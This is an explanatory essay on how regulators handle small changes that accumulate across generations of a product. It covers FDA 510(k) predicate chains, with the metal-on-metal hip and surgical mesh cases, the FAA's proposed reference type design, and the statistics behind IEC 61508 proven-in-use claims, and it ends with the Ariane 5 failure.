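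The comparison also limits the FDA's power to demand data. When the agency asks for information about technological differences, the law restricts it to the minimum needed to decide whether the devices are equivalent. It cannot use a 510(k) to make a company prove from scratch that a familiar design is safe. The FDA's 2023 draft lists a newly identified or increased risk in the predicate as a reason to ask for clinical data. This would help when a predicate turns out to be worse than expected, but only once someone has discovered the risk.

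According to Shapiro, the law does not authorise the FDA to disregard a previous clearance, which lets companies predict what evidence they will need. The agency can still correct its earlier decisions. By 2014 it had rescinded about 100 clearances, for reasons such as serious safety problems or fraudulent data. It can also move a whole type of device into Class III when new evidence shows that the risks are greater than it thought.

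Shapiro's case for concentrating on differences also depends on the claim that the elements of safety in most Class I and II devices can be considered separately. A company can test electrical safety, sterility, mechanical strength and the effect of materials on tissue one at a time, and add tests of the whole device as needed. This is reasonable for a coating on a knee implant, because engineers can list the ways it might fail. Software that interprets measurements from a patient's body is harder to divide up this way. The FDA's 2014 guidance advises that a company changing how such software analyses a patient's anatomy or physiology may have to test the device on patients to show that the new version performs like the old one.

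## How small approved differences add up over generations

Once the FDA has cleared a device, other companies can use it as the predicate for a new one. Shapiro compares this to judges building on precedent, and regards the resulting chain of comparisons as a controlled way for technology to evolve. But reviewers compare each new device only with its predicate. Small differences that they accept one at a time can add up to a large difference between the first device and the last, and nobody has to compare those two.

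Until 1990, companies had to trace their predicates back to a device on sale before the 1976 law. Congress then dropped the requirement, which Shapiro welcomes because reviews were no longer tied to 1976 technology. The old requirement did little to limit the total change, since companies could satisfy it through a chain of clearances.

### How far a chain can drift

Suppose each new device can carry 10 per cent more risk than its predicate without reviewers noticing. The risk could double within eight generations and reach about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰) after ten.

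Reviewers could easily miss a 10 per cent increase in a rare harm. If a device seriously injures 1 patient in 100, a 10 per cent increase brings the rate to 1.1 in 100. A clinical trial would need about 160,000 patients per device to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the rate rose by 10 per cent in each of ten generations, the last device would injure 2.6 patients in 100, and a trial comparing it with the original would need only about 1,100 patients per device.

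The factor of 2.6 is a worst case in which every unnoticed change makes the device more dangerous. If each change were equally likely to multiply or divide the risk by 1.1, only about 1 chain in 1,000 would have ten increases. Companies also fix faults, so a long chain can end in a safer device. The calculation shows only that approving every step does not guarantee a small total change.

This problem can arise in clinical non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the existing drug cures 80 per cent of patients. A drug that cures 76 per cent could pass in a large enough trial and become the standard for the next comparison. If four more replacements each lost another 4 points, the accepted drug would cure only 60 per cent. Statisticians call this drift "biocreep". One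 protection is to keep comparing new drugs with the treatment that has the best evidence, even after newer ones have passed.

Comparing every new device with the same fixed reference would limit the drift in devices too, but the 510(k) process has no such reference. If it did, and reviewers could still miss increases in risk of up to 10 per cent, a device's risk could never exceed 1.1 times the reference's without their noticing.

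*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term *predicate creep* for repeated clearances in which materials, power sources or the part of the body treated change slightly each time. It reports that researchers have identified this as one cause of well-known failures, including those of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes.

### The hip implant with 95 ancestors

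DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold a hip implant called the ASR XL, in which metal moves against metal. As the surfaces wore, they released debris, and the body's reaction to it destroyed soft tissue around the joint, leaving some patients with long-term disability. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the implant's predicates back through successive generations and found 95 different devices. There were fewer generations than devices because a company can claim equivalence to several devices, or to parts of them, and each may have had several predicates.

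Ardaugh and colleagues point out that the FDA never assessed many predicates for safety and effectiveness. A long chain of predicates may therefore contain little direct evidence that any of the devices was safe. A voluntary recall does not by itself disqualify a predicate, and almost all recalls are voluntary. Redberg told her university, UCSF (2013), that companies had recalled or withdrawn some of the predicates for metal-on-metal hips.

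The ASR XL was also a Class III device, and Congress had meant such devices to go through premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule that change for the Class III devices still using the 510(k). The FDA cleared the ASR XL through the 510(k) in July 2008 and had still not finished the transition as of December 2012, according to an account of the study by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Shapiro considers this a transitional problem that has no bearing on whether the 510(k) suits Class I and II devices. The delay does explain why such a risky implant could use the 510(k), but surgical mesh, which was in Class II, had similar problems.

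### From hernias to the pelvic floor

Surgeons use mesh to reinforce weakened tissue. In the 1990s they began implanting it through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop out of position. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) used FDA databases to build a family tree of mesh devices starting from two early products, Ethicon's Mersilene mesh and Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling.

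Researchers found 61 surgical mesh devices whose clearance ultimately relied on equivalence to two earlier devices, according to CTV News' *Inadequate surgical mesh regulation put women at risk*. They found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. Randomised trials were published a median of five years later, and some as many as 14 years later.

*Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* recounts that Mersilene, the predicate for ProteGen, was developed for hernia repair and had never been tested in the pelvic floor. In 1999 the FDA advised mesh companies to report how much pulling and bursting force their products could withstand, but not how well they withstood repeated loading. Researchers at the time knew little about the mechanical properties of the pelvic floor. A new mesh could therefore match its predicate in every required test and still be unsuitable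 for the pelvic floor.

The mesh case is only partly an example of gradual drift. The most important change, from hernias to the pelvic floor, came early, in a single step. Companies later compared their products with meshes already cleared for the new use, so no reviewer had to ask again whether that change was justified. A gap in the evidence can persist through a chain of comparisons even when the later products hardly change.

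*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* shows how many devices can descend from one with little public evidence behind it. It identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, including Mersilene with 183. Two of the 11 were on sale before the 1976 law, so the FDA's website had no information about their safety or effectiveness. Six others had no public summaries. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details, and none contained clinical data. The companies may have given the FDA more evidence than it published, but a later company or an outside researcher could not have checked the unpublished evidence.

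*Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* reports that ProteGen left the market as complications increased. Removing a predicate from the market does not automatically cancel earlier clearances that relied on it. The FDA moved transvaginal prolapse mesh into Class III in 2016, and it left the US market in 2019. By then, according to *Long-Term Outcomes of Restorelle® Direct Fix Anterior Mesh*, trials had shown that prolapse returned less often after mesh surgery than after repairs with the patient's own tissue, but that mesh patients had high rates of urinary incontinence, exposed mesh and bladder injury. Laboratory comparisons with an earlier mesh could not have revealed that trade-off.

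### Do problem predicates lead to recalls?

The hip and mesh cases became well known because the devices failed, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Two studies published in January 2023 looked for a pattern across many devices. In the larger one, Everhart and colleagues analysed 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, according to MedTech Dive. Companies had recalled 4,007 of them, or about 11 per cent. Devices that cited several predicates were more likely to have been recalled. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) suggests that new combinations of existing devices can affect safety in unexpected ways. The FDA prohibited split predicates because of the same hazard.

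The smaller study examined 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*, 44.1 per cent of these devices had predicates with Class I recalls of their own. That figure applies only to devices with serious recalls, which are a small minority of all cleared devices.

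Both studies linked characteristics of predicates to later recalls, but the link does not prove that the new devices inherited a flaw. A complicated device, such as an infusion pump, may be recalled often in every generation because it is hard to build, and its maker may cite more predicates because it has more parts. Whatever the reason for the link, a predicate's record can still help reviewers decide what to examine more closely.

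According to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA replied that fewer than 150 recalls in five years was a small number compared with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the 510(k) process. At about 3,000 clearances a year, 120,000 devices would represent some 40 years, so comparing them with five years of recalls makes recalls look rarer than they are.

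Better figures still support the FDA's main point. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, estimates that a 510(k) device had a 12.6 per cent chance of any recall within nine years and a 0.9 per cent chance of a Class I recall. For devices with premarket approval, the chances were 32.0 and 5.8 per cent. The FDA reserves premarket approval mainly for the riskiest products, so these higher rates do not mean that it makes devices more dangerous. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,194 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. Companies had recalled 6.2 per cent of them, and 0.3 per cent had a Class I recall.

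Most cleared devices are never seriously recalled. But a recall happens only after someone recognises a problem, and a small increase in a familiar complication may never lead to a recall. Low recall rates are therefore good evidence against frequent, obvious failures, but weaker evidence against slow drift.

### Shorter generations in AI devices

Drift can build up faster when companies cite very recent predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examines 155 AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) pathway in 2024. They had 141 different main predicates, of which 91 (64.5 per cent) also used AI. The other 50 did not, so the devices that cited them were compared with a different kind of technology.

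Companies used fourteen of the predicates for more than one device cleared in 2024. The median time from these predicates' clearance to their reuse was 1.4 years. At that pace, ten generations would take 14 years, although the median covers only these fourteen predicates and may not be typical.

Two products that the FDA clears by comparison with the same predicate can also differ more from each other than either does from the predicate. If one makes 10 per cent more errors than the predicate and the other makes 10 per cent fewer, the first makes about 22 per cent more errors than the second. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for analysing deposits in the heart's arteries, cautions that clearance does not show that current devices give comparable measurements. A hospital that switches between two cleared products cannot assume that a change in a patient's score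 reflects a change in the patient's condition.

### Why the FDA stopped focusing on a predicate's age

In November 2018 the FDA proposed discouraging companies from using old predicates. It considered publishing a list of devices cleared by comparison with older ones, starting with those whose predicates were more than ten years old. It also wanted companies to rely more on "objective performance criteria", or set targets for a type of device. Only the targets would directly limit drift, because a newer predicate can itself come from a long chain of modified devices.

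In 2019 the FDA asked for comments on the list and on whether to make some older devices ineligible as predicates. The responses persuaded the agency that age was a poor test. In its 2023 draft guidance on choosing predicates, the FDA explains that an older implant may have years of evidence of safe use, while a recently cleared device with software may have better cybersecurity. Preferring new predicates could therefore lead an implant maker to pass over the device with the best evidence of safety.

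The draft instead advises companies to choose, from the valid predicates, one that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods
- has continued to perform safely and as intended
- has no unresolved safety problems related to its design or use
- has not had a recall because of its design.

A company choosing a predicate for an infusion pump, for example, would search the FDA's databases of injuries and malfunctions. If one candidate had frequent battery failures that caused serious injuries, the company should choose another where possible. *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023), an FDA webinar transcript, gives the example of a bone sonometer whose only valid predicate has had a design-related recall. The sonometer's maker can still use that predicate, but should say in the public summary that it was the only one available and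 describe how its tests addressed the cause of the recall.

This advice could stop companies from copying a known flaw, and the public summaries would make chains easier to trace. The advice is less useful when harm takes longer to appear than the next product takes to develop. A search for recalls of DePuy's hip would have found nothing for two years after the FDA cleared it. A clean record also doesn't show how much a predicate differs from the last device in its chain that was tested in patients.

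The FDA issued the document in September 2023 as a draft "not for implementation" and invited comments for 90 days. Even a final version would let companies choose any valid predicate.

### A fixed reference for aircraft

Aviation authorities have tried to deal with accumulated change more directly. In the early 1950s, a company turned a popular single-engine, four-seat aeroplane into a twin, and the FAA's predecessor approved it by amending the existing certificate. According to the FAA's 1997 proposal for the changed product rule, the agency recognised that the second engine had made the aeroplane much more complex and greatly affected its handling, and it began requiring a new certificate for any change in the number of engines. This requirement covered one kind of large change, but a manufacturer could still alter a design substantially through a series of small changes.

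Under the current rule, the FAA adds up some of those steps, such as repeated weight increases, when it decides whether the latest change is significant. But according to the FAA committee's 2024 report, the count for an area restarts once the manufacturer gets a significant change to that area approved or brings the area up to the latest rules. An aircraft can therefore go through several significant changes and end up very different from the original.

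In 2020 Congress told the FAA to consider a time limit after which nobody could amend a type certificate. MITRE, a research organisation, weighed the costs and benefits and advised against it. A time limit would also be a crude measure of change, since it could block a small improvement to an old aircraft while allowing rapid changes to a new one.

A working group from the authorities of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan reached a similar conclusion about the time limit and recommended a fixed point of comparison instead. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), the group defines the reference type design as the configuration that received the original type certificate, unless the manufacturer has since earned a later reference. To decide whether a modified aircraft needs a new certificate, the FAA would compare it with the reference,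 however many approved versions lay in between. The FAA would still use the baseline to decide whether the latest change was significant.

The authorities also wanted objective criteria for how much total change is too much. The industry committee proposed that an airliner should need a new certificate if it differs from its reference in at least three of these five respects:

| Characteristic | Difference that would count |
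|---|---|
| Layout or construction | For example, a low wing becomes a high one, or an all-metal airframe becomes all-composite |
| Airframe | For example, fuselage length changes by more than 40 per cent, or wing area by more than 30 per cent |
| Systems | Accumulated changes extensively affect the aircraft's overall architecture or critical parts of the crew's controls and displays |
| Propulsion | The engines work on a different principle |
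| Thrust or weight | Either changes by more than 45 per cent |

The committee rejected a limit on thrust or weight alone. It compared two existing products that had grown by 87 and 30 per cent without needing a substantially complete investigation, and concluded that any single number would be too strict for some designs and too lenient for others. But its own test is also lenient. An airliner could become 50 per cent longer and 60 per cent heavier and still meet only two of the criteria. Extensive new flight-control software would meet at most one, even though the 737 MAX showed how much harm such a change can do.

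### How a manufacturer earns a new reference

If the reference configuration could never change, a manufacturer that brought an entire aircraft up to modern standards would get no credit for it in later comparisons. The authorities would therefore accept a later configuration as the reference if the manufacturer shows that the whole aircraft meets every applicable requirement in force on the application date, with no exceptions that allow compliance with older rules.

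The FAA committee objected to this condition in 2024. It wanted to allow some older rules when the design met the safety objectives of the newer ones. It argued that a ban on exceptions would discourage manufacturers from updating the whole aircraft before they had to. The authorities disagreed. In its July 2026 addendum, the committee accepts that the whole aircraft should meet the rules as of a single amendment, without exceptions.

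In return, the committee wants that amendment to stay fixed even if the project runs past the time limit on applications, which it says happens with many significant changes. For example, the re-engined airliner whose approval slipped by two years could still become a reference under Amendment 25-148, the standard in force when the manufacturer first applied, although its new engine controls must meet a later amendment.

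A manufacturer could request a new reference while certifying a modified aircraft or later. If it applied later and the original test articles or records no longer existed, it would have to recreate the evidence. It might also have to redesign areas still certified to older rules, as the maker of the hypothetical M2A did with its cargo compartments. One certificate could have several references, because manufacturers often develop different branches of an aircraft family at the same time.

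Becoming a reference in this way is much more demanding than becoming a predicate, because the aircraft has to meet a complete set of standards instead of resembling its predecessor. But the proposal leaves open how much of the proof must be new. The committee's 2024 definition required "a complete showing" for the entire product, while the 2026 version requires only that compliance of the whole product "is documented". A manufacturer might assemble that documentation from findings made years apart, which could show that each part complied with its rule without showing that anyone had recently examined how the parts work together.

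### What would happen to existing aircraft

According to the committee's 2024 report, manufacturers and officials have for decades decided whether a modified aircraft needs a new certificate by comparing it with the baseline. The authorities maintain that the rule was always meant to compare it with the original design or a later one that had been completely investigated. If the FAA adopted that reading, many existing aircraft would already be near or past the point where a new certificate is required.

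The committee therefore asked for a five-year transition and continuing relief for those aircraft. Their manufacturers could increase each measured characteristic, such as weight or wing area, by up to another 10 per cent without a complete investigation. Some aircraft already over the limit could also become references, although the committee accepted that their manufacturers would have to do more work to justify this.

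Manufacturers reasonably object that they invested in these designs under the old interpretation, and that a sudden limit could block improvements that make existing aircraft safer. But the relief would go to the aircraft that have changed most since anyone last assessed them as a whole. The committee's draft rule also exempts aircraft modified for special uses, such as firefighting, and "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA". That last exemption has no stated limit, so the effect of a fixed reference would depend heavily on how often the FAA used it.

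The FAA had aimed to update the changed product rule by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. In July 2026, the committee was still describing how the reference should work "if the FAA proceeds".

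## How operating history counts as evidence in functional safety

Under the proven-in-use route in IEC 61508, a supplier can offer a product's operating history as evidence that it is safe. For example, a supplier whose temperature sensors have run in many plants without a dangerous failure may ask an assessor to accept one in a new plant, even if the sensor's software was not developed to the standard. Aircraft and medical device makers mostly reuse the results of earlier tests and reviews instead.

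The standard comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and covers *safety functions*, the actions that electronic equipment takes to keep a machine or process safe. In a chemical plant, a safety function might detect that a reactor is overheating, open a relief valve and start emergency cooling. *Functional safety* is the field concerned with whether such functions work when needed.

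### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL), which limits how often it may fail dangerously. SIL 4 is the strictest. For functions that act continuously or often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. For functions that act no more than about once a year, it limits the probability of a dangerous failure on each *demand*, meaning each time the process needs the function to act.

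| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

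A function must fail less often than the higher rate in its band, and it may fail less often than the lower rate too. According to the textbook chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the lower rates for SIL 4 are included because the standard does not allow claims of greater reliability than that.

The standard also distinguishes two kinds of failure. *Random hardware failures* come from physical deterioration, so they can happen at any time. *Systematic failures* come from mistakes, such as design or programming errors, and happen again whenever the same circumstances arise. Software does not wear out, and IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic.

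Engineers can use data on hardware components to estimate how often the hardware will fail. For software, the standard sets no numerical target but recommends development methods, which become more demanding at higher SILs. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls this an apparent oddity. A safety function cannot meet its numerical target if its software fails too often, yet the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated it.

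### Three routes for existing software

IEC 61508 gives companies three ways to justify using existing software in a new safety function. Under Route 1S, the developer shows that it followed the standard when it wrote the software. Under Route 2S, "proven in use", the company relies on the software's operating record. Under Route 3S, for software with neither kind of evidence, the company assembles the missing evidence afterwards, including a full specification for the new application and documented reviews and tests of all the code. If the software has functions the new system does not need, the company must show that they cannot interfere with safety.

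A company can combine the routes. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors from The 61508 Association, gives an example in which the operating record supports an earlier release, which becomes the baseline. The company uses Route 3S for the changes between that release and the present one, and Route 1S for all later development.

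Under Route 2S, a good operating record can replace the design requirements for dealing with systematic failures, according to Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*. The company must still calculate the rate of dangerous random hardware failures, meet the limits on hardware architecture and show how the system behaves when it detects a fault.

### How many hours are enough

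Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*), which shrinks as either the rate or the time increases.

An engineer who has recorded *T* hours without a dangerous failure can work backwards from this. A high failure rate would make such a clean record very unlikely. If the engineer wants confidence *C*, the highest rate still compatible with the record is the one that would produce a clean record with probability 1 − *C*:

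e^(−λ*T*) = 1 − *C*, so λ = −ln(1 − *C*) / *T*

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the rate is at most 3/*T*. For 99 per cent, it is at most 4.6/*T*. Nearly the same formula works for demands. If the probability of failure per demand is *p*, the probability of *N* correct responses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small.

Ladkin and Littlewood calculate how much failure-free operation it takes to show that software meets the limit for each SIL:

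| SIL | Hours, 95 per cent confidence | Hours, 99 per cent confidence | Demands, 95 per cent confidence | Demands, 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 30 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 300 | 460 |
| 3 | 30 million | 46 million | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 300 million | 460 million | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The figures for demands match IEC 61508 less exactly than the figures for hours. The standard measures how often a function is unavailable when a demand arrives, but the calculation measures how often the software responds wrongly, which can happen even when it is available.

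A supplier needs 30 million failure-free operating hours to show with 95 per cent confidence that a component fails dangerously no more than once in 10 million hours. A single unit would take more than 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, but 10,000 units running continuously would take 125 days.

Long service can be weak evidence when few copies are in use. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) describes studying a company's claim that its software was suitable for new US nuclear reactors because it had run for four or five decades without failing. One copy running for 50 years would accumulate about 440,000 hours. That is enough for SIL 1 at 95 per cent confidence, but only about a seventh of what SIL 2 requires.

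IEC's own guidance, in Annex D of Part 7, sets the hours at ten times those in the table above. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip maker's explanation of the method, shows that the annex uses the lowest failure rate in each SIL's band. Thirty million hours therefore support SIL 3 on Ladkin and Littlewood's calculation but only SIL 2 under the annex. The annex may be stricter because a component is only part of a safety function, so it should account for only part of the failures the function is allowed.

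The method can also allow for failures. If one dangerous failure occurs, the example requires about 47 million hours instead of 30 million. But some engineers accept only a record with no failures, because they think a developer who finds a systematic fault should fix it and start counting again.

### Process plants and cars

IEC 61511, the standard for process industries such as chemicals and oil, includes a similar argument called *prior use*. It helps plant owners who want to keep familiar equipment that nobody has assessed under IEC 61508. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) warns that both standards are very demanding. At a minimum, the user needs recorded hours in operation, data that separate safe from dangerous failures, records of the device's software revisions, and evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable. The user can ask a supplier to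 do the assessment but remains responsible for it.

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which uses the same formula with 70 per cent confidence. This reduces the 30 million hours in the example to 12 million but makes a wrong acceptance more likely. A component whose true failure rate was exactly at the limit would have a 30 per cent chance of completing the required hours without a failure, compared with 5 per cent under the stricter calculation. Analog Devices notes that car makers use the result only to show that the failure rate from all causes is low enough, while under IEC 61508 it is evidence that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults.

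### What the calculation assumes

The formula is simple, and assessors told Ladkin and Littlewood that many developers want to enter their operating hours and read off a SIL. This generally doesn't work because the operating record rarely satisfies the formula's assumptions.

**The component must be the same throughout.** When software fails dangerously, engineers usually change it, and in reliability terms the changed software is a new item. The 61508 Association accepts adding up the operating hours of several releases only if the supplier gives a quantitative justification for treating them as one. IEC's technical specification *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) also requires hardware features such as the processor, memory and clock to be identical in the old and new uses.

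Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, invents a temperature sensor to show why. The supplier has installed 100 sensors with the same software version, and they have run for more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure. That is enough for SIL 1 even at 99 per cent confidence. The manufacturer of some supporting chips then discontinues them. The supplier fits replacements after convincing an assessor that they execute every instruction exactly as the old chips did.

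A new customer installs the sensor in a plant that becomes extremely hot for a few hours every day. The earlier plants became that hot only in emergencies, after which the operators shut them down and the sensor restarted. The new chips cope less well with the heat and sometimes report four errors at once. The software has room to log two such bursts, but the third overflows its memory and the software stops. The sensor now fails about once every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows only about one dangerous failure in ten years. All 100 original sensors had the same fault, but their operation had never exposed it.

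**The conditions of use must be the same.** The sensor had also met a new operational profile. Suppose a program fails on a rare combination of inputs that occurs once in a billion hours in the old plants but once in 1,000 hours in a new one. The program would have a 97 per cent chance of running for 30 million hours in the old plants without failing, but in the new plant it would fail about every six weeks.

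Sources disagree about how close the match must be. The 61508 Association asks assessors to check that the profiles are "similar", while Ladkin and Littlewood insist that they must be identical. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The software does not perform its safety function in this mode, and its operating history normally excludes time spent in it. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there, even if every other input matches the record.

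Some relevant conditions may not appear in the operating record. Ladkin and Littlewood recount how a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The software did not need location information, and the developer had tried to avoid any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. An operating record from places with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence.

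**Every dangerous failure must reach the record.** Backup equipment can hide a failure, and users may ignore a malfunction that disappears when they restart the device. If users report only one dangerous failure in ten, a record with no reported failures must be ten times as long to support the same claim as one with full reporting. The 61508 Association therefore expects suppliers to justify their estimate of the true fault rate as well as the reported one.

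Suppliers may know little about either. In *RE : Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, an exchange among safety engineers, Ricque (2013) knew of no manufacturer in the industries behind the standard with a solid process for collecting data from users. Some manufacturers adjusted their reliability estimates according to how many units came back for repair, but customers usually threw away a faulty circuit board unless it was attached to something expensive. Suppliers can also overestimate how much their products run, because some sit in storage as spares. The 61508 Association does not count licences sold in untraceable blocks, since there is no evidence that anyone used them.

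**Failures must be independent of what happened earlier.** The formula treats a failure as equally likely in every hour of operation. In the example of 10,000 units running for 125 days, each unit accumulates only 3,000 hours. If the software contains a counter that overflows after 5,000 hours without a restart, the record will show no failures from it, but all the units will fail at about the same time less than three months later. Thirty million hours spread across many units can therefore miss a fault that would have appeared in a single unit after seven months. Adding units also adds less evidence when they all do the same job and receive nearly the same inputs.

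The assumption is easiest to justify for software that returns to a known starting state after each use, such as some protection systems in nuclear power plants. The software can store earlier inputs while it responds to a demand, for instance to calculate how fast a temperature is rising, as long as nothing carries over to the next demand.

But protection systems of this kind rarely have to act, so evidence builds up slowly. With one demand a year each, 100 units would need three years to collect the 300 demands for SIL 2 at 95 per cent confidence, and 30 years for SIL 3.

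### The dispute over software failures

In the exchange with Ricque, the engineer Matthew Squair argues that operating hours have no bearing on software safety. If a program contains a fatal fault that its current environment never triggers, it could run there for one year or a thousand without failing, and the fault would still be present. Squair argues that hours are a sensible measure of exposure for random failures, but software failures are systematic. If a thousand hours in one environment show that the program is safe, it is unclear why one hour would not show the same.

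*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* replies that a program can respond predictably to each input even though the inputs arrive unpredictably. A program that always fails on a particular pattern of sensor readings will fail as often as that pattern occurs. If the plant produces that pattern at random, the failures are also random, and engineers can estimate their rate.

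A thousand hours of operation are better evidence than one because a longer record contains more of the inputs that the plant can produce. At 95 per cent confidence, one failure-free hour shows only that the program fails less than about three times an hour. A thousand failure-free hours lower that limit to about three failures per thousand hours, but they still don't show that the program has no faults.

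Squair's example is still a good objection to a common misuse of operating records. The program's thousand years in one place would show that it rarely fails there, but not that it is safe elsewhere. The calculation does not show that either, because it assumes that the operational profile stays the same. The argument about systematic failures therefore does not rule out statistics for software. The better reason for doubt is that suppliers can seldom show that their records meet the calculation's conditions.

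Ladkin and Littlewood share that doubt. They write that statistical evaluation is rarely enough by itself, and that assessors usually also need to know how the software works inside. Operating systems are a particularly difficult case, although Annex D describes them as especially suitable for the statistical approach. An operating system keeps information in memory from one task to the next, so its whole run from start-up to shutdown counts as a single long input sequence. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that the same sequence is very unlikely to occur twice. Even a log of 100 million failure-free hours covers only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and nobody can realistically show that future runs will repeat the ones it covers.

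If assessors apply the conditions strictly, a supplier with good records can be worse off than one with poor records. In Ladkin's story, the sensor company repairs its software and collects another 500,000 failure-free hours, this time in the harsh conditions. That satisfies SIL 1, but a new customer wants SIL 2, and the record is 2.5 million hours too short. A competitor with much thinner records has followed the recommended development methods, so it can offer its sensor for SIL 2 and wins the order. It can do so because the standard does not require developers who follow those methods to demonstrate a failure rate.

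### Stricter rules and the third edition

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. Ladkin objects that it accepts a previous use that is only "sufficiently similar" to the new one. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), he reported that the German national committee considered the criteria inappropriate. Most experts also thought it implausible that companies would have enough good data even for SIL 2. The German committee drafted stricter conditions that year with advice from Littlewood, and in 2016 IEC issued its technical specification on reusing software.

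Under the specification, the supplier must document every combination of inputs, order of operations and timing that its claim covers and that will occur in the new use. Each combination must have occurred before with the same relative frequency as it will in the new use. The supplier must also analyse and test the software together with the hardware it will run on. Even then, the supplier can make a proven-in-use claim only for SIL 1 and SIL 2.

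Ricque predicted in 2013 that requirements strict enough for software would make the argument from operating history useless for plant owners, and that manufacturers might be able to apply it only to very small pieces of embedded software. Ricque also expected a conflict with IEC 61511, because many plant owners wanted to keep using equipment that had worked well and were trying to loosen that standard's rules.

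The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring the 2016 specification into the main standard. According to IEC (2026), it will also extend the requirements to systematic capability 3 and 4. *Systematic capability* is a rating of how well a component guards against systematic faults, on a scale that corresponds to the four SILs. IEC has also revised Annex D, adding explanations and examples.

Voting on both parts closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC has not yet published them. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. The new edition could open Route 2S to software for the most critical functions, but the amount of evidence required would still limit who could use it. To reach SIL 4 at 95 per cent confidence, a supplier with 10,000 units in continuous use would need almost three and a half years without a dangerous failure.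 If it changed the software during that time, it would have to justify counting the earlier hours.

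## What an operating record is worth after a change

A supplier that changes its software has a long operating record for the old version and none for the new one. Under IEC 61508, an assessor generally cannot count the old hours toward the new version, which can seem wasteful when the change is small. Companies often argue that the new version must be at least as good as the one customers have used for years, but Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 show how this argument can fail. Software reliability researchers have since worked out what an assessor must believe to count the old record.

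### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. That system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

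Part of the software aligned the system before launch and did nothing useful after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this ability once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it. The board presumed that the project thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

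The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4's path, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran identical software, shut down less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

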